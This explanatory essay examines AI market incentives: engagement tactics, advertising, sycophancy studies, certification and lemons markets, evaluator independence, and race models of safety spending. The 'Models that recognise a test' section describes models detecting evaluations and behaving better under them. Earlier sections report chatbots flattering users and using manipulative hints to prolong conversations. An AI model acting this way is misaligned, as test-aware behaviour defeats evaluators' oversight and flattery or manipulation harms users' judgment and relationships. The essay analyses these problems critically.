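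Hinting that there was something more to say kept people in the conversation about six times as long as a neutral farewell did. This was a large effect, at 1.02 standard deviations (*d*). Curiosity explained part of it, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read a sample of messages from people who kept writing after any of the five tactics, and about three quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

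Clingy and coercive replies made people much more likely to say they would quit, which makes them a commercial risk. The hint did not have this effect, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tracked both time in the app and cancellations would therefore see no reason to remove the hint, the most effective tactic. The harm in these experiments was small, about 80 seconds of someone's time. The experiments did not test whether repeated hints build a habit over months, and what people say about a fictional app may not match what they would do with a companion they know.

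### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives companies that run general-purpose chatbots a similar reason to prolong conversations, as it did for social media companies. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads for users of ChatGPT's free version and its $8-a-month Go plan. According to the announcement, quoted by Willison, the more expensive personal plans and the business plans would stay ad-free. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year in under 200 days. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

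OpenAI promised at the outset that advertisements would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that the company would not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how advertisements are kept separate from answers. One system writes the reply. Another turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching advertisements, while a language model reads the chat and suggests candidates. OpenAI's software thus uses a private conversation to choose an advertisement without showing the conversation to the advertiser.

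The separation keeps an advertiser's message out of the answer, but it leaves open how OpenAI trains the model that writes the answers. Advertising revenue is roughly

users × messages per user × advertisements per message × price per advertisement.

A chattier or more flattering model can raise the number of messages, regardless of which system picks the advertisements. Advisor Perspectives (2026) expects the promise about time to be the hardest to keep, and Reece doubts that a company can earn money from advertisements without seeking more of users' time. The promise also does not cover messages, return visits or the ratings that OpenAI blames in its account of the GPT-4o update.

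OpenAI has given some evidence in its own favour. It says it judges ChatGPT by whether people solve their problems, and it has added reminders to take a break, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT’s Goal*. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the advertisements had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. But the April 2025 update had also done well on the company's own measures. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* objects that users cannot check whether training has biased an answer towards a product. The objection is sound, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has biased any answers. Advertising is still a small part of the company's revenue, and it could lose subscribers if people suspected that advertisers had paid for its answers.

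### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 US adults. In the longest, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks. The researchers chose dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship.

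By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They were also almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. These effects are small, and the flattered group spent no less time with others. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result needs to be replicated. Their explanation is that the chatbot made people feel nearly as well understood as their friends did, which made the friends seem less special.

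In another experiment, a separate group of 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Since the two groups of participants did not overlap, the experiments don't show that the people who choose flattery are the ones it harms.

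Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result with 1,510 US adults and 30 mostly economic decisions, such as how much to invest or to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot in some of the tasks, and then decided. With an ordinary chatbot, 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning. Talking to it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently helped by the other 38% of its arguments. Of 249 researchers who forecast the result, 82% had expected flattery to drive people further apart.

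A more flattering version, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, removed nearly all of this benefit. Users rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference could be chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Every model favoured the user's side, but the bias had not grown significantly since 2024.

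The two sets of results are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one whose affirming language they had removed, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with a higher level of it. People seem to want some affirmation but to tire of more, and developers may already supply about the amount they like. That should reassure anyone who fears that chatbots will become ever more servile. But the amount people like may still be too much for someone deciding whether to end a friendship.

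### Is this a market failure?

In economics, a market failure occurs when buyers and sellers each pursue their own interests and the result is worse than an available alternative. Flattery that people knowingly enjoy is not a failure in this sense. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied were isolated or coping with trauma and wanted affirmation. Others disliked the flattery and checked for it by feeding the chatbot ideas they knew to be bad, putting the same question to a rival model, or telling the chatbot to play a critic.

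*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support, and on diaries that some of them kept. Participants valued a listener that was cheap, always available and did not judge them. Many knew that the chatbot might make them dependent or take their side too readily, but kept using it because the alternatives were worse. One could not pay $200 for therapy. Another said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through". For these people, much of the problem is the market for mental health care, which a less agreeable chatbot would not fix.

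The case for a market failure rests on costs that users do not see or do not bear. Few people would trace a slight disappointment with their friends to a chatbot they like. The friends bear some of the cost as well, since the flattering chatbot in the three-week experiment gave more self-centred advice than the others. There are also signs of unmet demand. In the choice experiment, 45.4% of people preferred the neutral or the challenging chatbot, yet all 102 models in the other study took the user's side. (They all received the same instructions, written to imitate a consumer chatbot, which may have hidden some differences.)

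Anderson and colleagues propose that developers offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, in which users could pick a "coach" that challenges them. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that choice is enough, because most of their participants chose a flattering chatbot when they had an alternative. But those participants chose after three short exchanges, without knowing what each chatbot was for. Someone who deliberately picks a coach when calm might choose differently.

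Business customers have a stronger reason to want candour, since a model's errors cost them money, but there is little direct evidence about what they choose. One Reddit user who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up tested it with weak business ideas and complained that it supported them all. Even a large company that wants candour may not get it, because the employees who rate the answers are rarely the ones who sign the contract. If a developer trains a single model for everyone, ordinary users' reactions also affect the model the company buys.

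## Why buyers cannot tell which AI deserves trust

A company that buys an AI system can count the hours it saves and the errors its staff catch, but it can't easily see whether the system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, or how well it would withstand a determined attacker. The developer usually knows more about this than the customer does, which economists call an *information asymmetry*. This can keep careful developers from earning back what they spend on safety, even when customers would pay for a safer product.

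### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained the problem using the example of used cars. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Owners find out over time whether their car is good, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and the owners of middling cars stop selling too.

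Akerlof showed that the whole market can vanish in this way. Suppose that car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p, owners offer only cars of quality p or less. The average car on offer has quality p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer. That is always less than the price, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

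A simpler version fits AI. Suppose half the systems on the market are worth 100 to a customer and cost 80 to supply, because their developers pay for thorough testing and safeguards. The other half are worth 40 and cost 30. If customers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, with a gain of 20 on each good system and 10 on each bad one. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value,

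½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70.

The careful developers would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave the market or stop being careful. Customers realise that the remaining systems are worth 40 and pay 40. The gain of 20 on each good system is lost, but sales continue, so a booming AI market is not evidence against the argument.

The outcome depends on the share q of systems that are good at the start. Customers will pay 40 + 60q, which covers the good developers' costs only when q is at least two thirds. A single developer can do little to raise that share. In a market of 100 equal sellers, one that turns its bad system into a good one spends 50 more but raises the average value by only 0.6, and its competitors get nearly all the benefit.

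Unlike used-car buyers, who buy a particular car once, AI customers use the product every day and can leave. Akerlof noted that brand names help because disappointed customers can punish a brand by buying less of it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have brands to protect. But customers can punish only the failures they notice, so the lemons argument applies more to fairness, security and the handling of private data than to everyday reliability.

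### What a certificate has to do

*Certification* is a statement by a body other than the seller that a system or organisation meets a stated standard. Suppose a certificate costs 10 and only good systems can get one. A good developer now spends 90, sells at 100 and makes a profit of 10. Bad systems sell without a certificate at 40, and the market works again.

If bad developers can also get the certificate for 10, they will, because it raises their profit on each sale from 10 to 60 (100 − 30 − 10). Once every system has a certificate, customers go back to paying 70, and the good developers, whose costs have risen to 90, leave even sooner than before.

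The certifier can make some mistakes. If every bad developer applied and one in five got through, a certified system would be worth

(100 + 0.2 × 40) / 1.2 = 90

on average, which only just covers the good developer's costs. With these numbers, a certifier that lets through more than a fifth of the bad systems drives out the good ones.

### Why good developers can't simply publish the facts

If a good developer could prove its quality at no cost, it would publish the proof and wouldn't need a certificate. Customers would then assume that any competitor that didn't publish proof was worse. Economists have shown that nearly every seller discloses its quality under these conditions.

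Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI companies face different conditions, because a developer that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors its weaknesses. In court, a risk the developer recorded but did not fix can hurt it more than one it never acknowledged. A competitor that says little avoids these risks. Customers can't verify what the candid developer publishes, so it gains only limited trust by publishing. The argument is plausible, but it explains why companies disclose too little better than it explains why they disclose anything. Frontier developers publish long system cards, perhaps because large customers and the press would notice if they stopped.

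The authors also argue that the market rewards speed and engagement, and that spending on responsible AI brings in no matching return. They do cite surveys by Bain and IBM in which companies that invested in governance could adopt AI faster, so care and speed are not always opposed. But the company pays at the start, and outsiders see little of the work and may not notice when it ends. Meta has disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft has eliminated its Ethics & Society division, and someone using their products would not see either change.

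Investors also seem to have trouble judging AI companies, though they might be expected to look more closely than customers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey by Nixon and Vromen (2026) of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% (eight people) rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and investors can say that responsible companies do better without investing accordingly. Still, investors who admit they can't judge a company's responsible-AI practices are unlikely to be pricing them accurately.

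### Tests of models and results in use

Even an honest developer and a keen customer need a way to measure trustworthiness. Most tests examine a model's outputs, such as its benchmark scores or how often it refuses harmful requests, rather than the real-world results that Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certified. For example, testing a model that ranks job applicants could show that it treats men and women alike, but could not reveal the harm done at a company whose managers overrule it only when it recommends a woman.

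Some tests also began as advertising. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, writes that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models' skill at mathematics and programming. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told her that many evaluations ignore how often a model introduces security flaws into the software it writes, or how much its answers vary with the wording of a prompt. (Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has a commercial interest in finding the usual tests inadequate.)

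More auditing tools would not necessarily help. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 435 AI auditing tools, which also drew on interviews with 35 practitioners. Many of the tools supported evaluation, but the study found few institutional mechanisms for turning an audit's findings into consequences for the company.

To test whether existing schemes fill the gap, the paper scores ten, drawn from each main category. The table gives their scores on the three dimensions that matter most to a buyer.

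| Instrument | Type | Evidence of impact | Assurance | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessments | Intergovernmental guidance | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and guidance | Intergovernmental guidance | Partial | Partial | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guide | Partial | Partial | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law | Partial | Strong | Partial |
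| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management standard | None | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety | Benchmark | None | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Government assessment tool | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Certification | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Consumer label | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Corporate toolkits | Company software | Partial | None | None |

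Most of the ten did well on measurement and credibility, but only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, gave buyers a strong signal. None requires evidence that a system benefits anyone, so a company could meet the ISO standard, the EU's high-risk rules and the NIST framework and still sell a product that doesn't benefit its users.

The paper appeared under the name of the Digital Trust Council, which promotes certification, and the authors did the scoring themselves. Their choice of dimensions also favours their conclusion, since NIST never meant its guide to be a label for shoppers. They describe eight dimensions, but their table has only seven. The Digital Trust Label is also a problem for their argument, because it already combines strong assurance with a strong market signal, yet by their own account the market still fails to reward trustworthy AI. They would answer that the label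 lacks proof of benefit. But benefit is what customers can most easily judge for themselves, so it seems at least as likely that too few of them look for a label.

### The seal that untrustworthy websites wanted

Shoppers on the early commercial internet similarly couldn't tell which unfamiliar websites would misuse their personal details. A certifier called TRUSTe sold websites privacy seals to display, for up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether websites with the seal were more trustworthy than those without it.

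For about half a million of the most visited websites, Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form it found and counted the messages that arrived. It also used isolated virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware.

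| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. A seal should raise a shopper's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones, but 0.17% of trustworthy sites held this seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with forms or downloads, which can fail more of the tests. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single address registered there received 485 emails a week.

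Bad sites had good reason to want the seal. Shoppers already trusted well-known shops, so a seal gained those shops little, whereas an unknown site with something to hide could use it to borrow a good name. TRUSTe's first members were mostly reputable companies, and shoppers who had learned to trust the seal from them were slow to notice when the membership changed. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members of January 1998, but 3.4% among the 1,554 of January 2006. (This comparison applies recent ratings to old membership lists, so it assumes that sites did not change their behaviour.)

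The seal was also easy to get. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves, and it earned a fee only when it accepted a site. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) had disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to make changes before they passed. Both claims may be true, but they don't show that the seal identifies trustworthy sites, because a certifier can reject some applicants and still attract a group that is worse than the average website. A better defence is that Edelman measured the wrong thing. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answers that shoppers took the seal as a general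 sign of good conduct, which seems right. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

A competing seal from BBBOnLine, part of a long-established American business association, had stricter entry rules. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites, or about 1%, were untrustworthy. Edelman credits the closer checks, but with only three bad sites the difference could be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, the seal was associated with slightly worse behaviour, though that could also be chance. The strict rules also created a backlog of applicants and kept membership low, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the privacy seal to newcomers.

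### Why SOC 2 spread

SOC 2 is a standard for auditing how securely service providers protect their customers' data. No law made it compulsory. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how business customers began to demand an independent security report before signing a contract, so suppliers had to obtain one to stay in the market. They hope certificates for trustworthy AI will spread in the same way.

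Differences between customers probably explain much of the contrast with TRUSTe. A shopper only glances at a logo, whereas a bank choosing a supplier has staff who can read an audit report, ask about its gaps and refuse to sign. The bank also suffers if the supplier loses the bank's records. Big customers of AI companies are in a similar position on confidentiality and reliability, so a certificate for those qualities has a fair chance of working.

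The analogy is weaker for qualities that mainly protect strangers, such as resistance to misuse, because a bank has little reason to demand proof of them. A government could demand that proof as a customer, as the United States did with secure computers in the 1980s. SOC 2's spread is evidence that customers demand it, but not that it makes data safer. The paper gives no figures on whether audited companies lose fewer records, and TRUSTe also had hundreds of customers who renewed every year.

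### Who pays the evaluators

Frontier models have no settled certificate yet, but outside evaluators already do work similar to certification. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give some of these evaluators access to the company much like an employee's, and it signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to use outside auditors.

Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting company Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The paper acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, while saying that pooled or government money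 would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the first of these, because its consultants help companies adopt AI and a damning report on Claude would reflect badly on a product Accenture relies on.

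METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, says it takes no money from frontier developers, so it avoids the conflict that weakened TRUSTe. But it has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended.

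Evaluators also have indirect financial ties to AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell. The follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the Forum's detailed rules for overlooking recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers. The rules also can't remove the worry that a harsh evaluator won't be invited back.

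None of these critics identifies a finding that such ties distorted. Companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well placed to judge its models. Both sides have a point, and independence and expertise conflict because a certifier with no links to the industry might miss problems that a former employee would quickly spot.

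The developer's control over access and publication may matter more than friendships. In October 2026, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the cuts, which is more than TRUSTe's customers learned. But readers have to take the conclusions largely on METR's word.

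The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess, but they let Anthropic choose the evaluator. Gyges objects that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has there. OpenAI likewise set the terms when it signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

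### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator with full independence and access could still get the wrong answer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that frontier models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed their software to recognise the laboratory and cheat, but a language model can learn to behave this way in training without anyone intending it.

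A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort its score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it sees no sign of a test, and never when it does see one. If it recognises 80% of the evaluator's tasks as tests, it will misbehave in 0.2 × 5% = 1% of them, and the evaluator will underestimate the problem by a factor of five. Running more similar tests would narrow the margin of error around the 1% figure without correcting it.

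In the lemons problem, the seller knows that the car is bad, but a developer whose model recognises the tests may sell an unsafe system in good faith. An outside certifier that runs the same tests will make the same mistake. According to the paper, METR has concluded that testing before release is no longer enough to hold developers to account. Evaluators can also study how the company trains a model and what the model does in real use. Mills reports that models now give less information about how they arrive at their answers, so even this may be getting harder.

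### Is certification feasible, and is it legitimate?

One objection is that nobody can yet measure what a certifier would have to vouch for. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that developers already produce much of the evidence, including test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that a certifier would mainly have to standardise and verify it. They propose several tiers. The lowest would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already have, and the higher ones would require more proof of good outcomes. They base this on LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings, in which a building can be certified without excelling on every criterion.

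The reply makes certification easier to start, but the first certificates would mean less because much of the existing evidence comes from the model tests that the paper itself calls inadequate. Partial credit also works better for rating buildings than for certifying AI safety. A building that wastes water can make up for it by saving energy, but good documentation doesn't make up for a system that leaks medical records.

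The authors take more seriously the possibility that customers won't care about trustworthiness, since many choose on price, convenience or brand. They accept that a label alone would then change little, so they want purchasing rules, insurance prices and investors' due diligence to take certificates into account. That would help, but it means persuading insurers and purchasing departments to act first, and they find AI as hard to judge as everyone else does.

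Others object that elected governments, not private certifiers, should set the rules. The authors agree that law has more authority and enforcement power. In their scheme, law sets the minimum, technical standards define it in detail, and certifiers check compliance. Certifiers can begin this work while legislation catches up. The authors point to Connecticut, which in June 2026 created a pilot programme for independent organisations that verify whether AI systems meet goals set by the state.

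The history of TRUSTe gives some reason to doubt that certificates and law will reliably support each other. According to Edelman, the companies behind TRUSTe wanted private certification as an alternative to regulation by the US Federal Trade Commission, and in 1999 the commission endorsed such certification instead of comprehensive rules. A weak certificate can therefore delay a law as well as mislead customers. Edelman suggests making certifiers legally liable when they negligently approve a bad site, and publishing the complaints they receive. Liability would give certifiers a reason to reject paying applicants, but it would also raise the fee. In the example of the AI market, any fee above 20 would leave the good developer with no profit.

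## How competition changes what companies spend on safety

A developer may spend too little on safety even if customers can judge its products perfectly, because a rival that spends less can release sooner. Economists study this problem with *race models*, in which companies choose between speed and safety and each company's payoff depends on everyone's choices. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing its own choice alone. Most of these models have equilibria in which companies take more risk than they would if they could agree on a pace. The models differ on how much the number of rivals matters, how large the danger must be before any company holds back, and whether companies ever slow down without a law.

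### The basic race

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the rules as follows. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids a disaster with probability s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

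Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is content to lose only if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, it chooses 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. If the teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the leader can choose 0.4, and the probability falls to 60%. An agreement to share the winner's profits would reduce e.

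Adding teams makes close races more likely. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, the average probability of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

### More companies, more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides a budget between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays AGI. A catastrophe hurts every company, whoever caused it.

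If more companies share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of companies passes a critical point, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the winner.

An invented example shows how it can be rational for a company to keep racing to build AGI even when the winner should expect a loss. Five equal companies compete for a prize worth 100. AGI has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which each company loses 200, so its expected value to the winner is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. A company that drops out while the others continue still faces the risk of catastrophe, so it expects −80. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects 0.2 × 60 − 80 = −68. Each company therefore does better by staying in, though all five would prefer that nobody built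 AGI.

A worse catastrophe doesn't deter companies from racing in this example, because the loss is the same whether or not a given company takes part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which players choose when to deploy. They race however large the shared catastrophe is.

The critical number of companies also determines whether extra money makes AGI safer. Below that number, giving each company more resources speeds up AGI but makes it safer, because companies spend part of the money on safety. Above it, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few companies. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model also offers a self-interested explanation for why AI companies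 ask for regulation, since a rule that binds them all relieves each of the pressure to keep up.

### When companies might slow down unaided

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks when profit-seeking companies would hold back without a rule requiring it. In its model, two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk can grow with the distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

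A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no risk. Both do better by pacing if the *effective hazard*, the constant risk equivalent to racing from the threshold, is greater than

(1 − g)(α − β).

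For example, suppose that when all companies race, their profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety advances at half the speed of racing. Slowing down to match safety would then lower each company's profit growth by 5 percentage points, which is worthwhile if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above 5%.

Two companies may race even when both would gain from restraint, because one that speeds up alone also takes profit from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, and pacing is the only one when risk is high. In between, both are possible, so two identical industries could behave quite differently depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety progress and more patient companies favour pacing, but a race is still possible even when safety progresses at close to racing speed.

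This is the most hopeful of the models, and it rests on the generous assumption that safety advances by itself, at no cost to either company, and that both can see where the threshold is. It can therefore explain when companies might slow down, but not how much they would spend on safety research.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the several motives that push a developer to hurry. In the model, three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the final payoffs of all three. Reaching the more advanced AI earlier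 improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value.

Delay lets safety knowledge accumulate, which lowers the *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might occur. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^−H. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers H by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

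where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the contest supplies the remaining 7.5. A single rule that binds all three removes the last two parts, so the industry would accept a month of delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

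The table gives Gan's results, with the duration in the third row calculated from the paper's formula.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Duration (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
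| One rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Removing the contest lowers the probability of catastrophe by 63 points, which is 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule. If each developer already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the difference. The contest and the shared hazard multiply each other's effects, so the share due to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause.

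Gan took the figure of 50% spent on research from a scenario and chose κ to reproduce it, so it isn't a finding either. The calculation shows only that impatience and shared hazard can't explain such a fast race on their own, not that the contest causes real companies to hurry. The 75% risk comes from the same scenario, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, and the model can't reproduce the 50% figure when the risk is below about 12%. The payoffs also leave out what companies earn from customers during the race.

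If one developer adopts the slowest pace in the table, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. If all three developers raise safety research from 5% to 25% with no limit on speed, they respond to the lower danger by raising capability research to 75%. The risk then falls to 54%, compared with 4% under a common speed limit with the same safety research.

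### A payoff table

A smaller game makes the temptation easier to see. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, simplify an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (2019), in which ignoring safety saves money and time. Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. They split a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed, 1 for Safe and 1.5 for Unsafe, and a Safe company pays 1 for its precautions. A company's payoff per round is therefore:

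| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A company earns 1.4 more by choosing Unsafe, whether its rival chooses Safe (2.4 instead of 1.0) or Unsafe (2.0 instead of 0.6). At least within a round, two Unsafe companies also earn more than two Safe ones, 2.0 each instead of 1.0. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where both players end up worse off when each follows its own incentive.

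The danger of playing Unsafe builds up over the race. The game has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has advanced further wins 100, or each gets 50 if they tie. A winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability, p. A company that loses the race keeps its small earnings and faces no setback.

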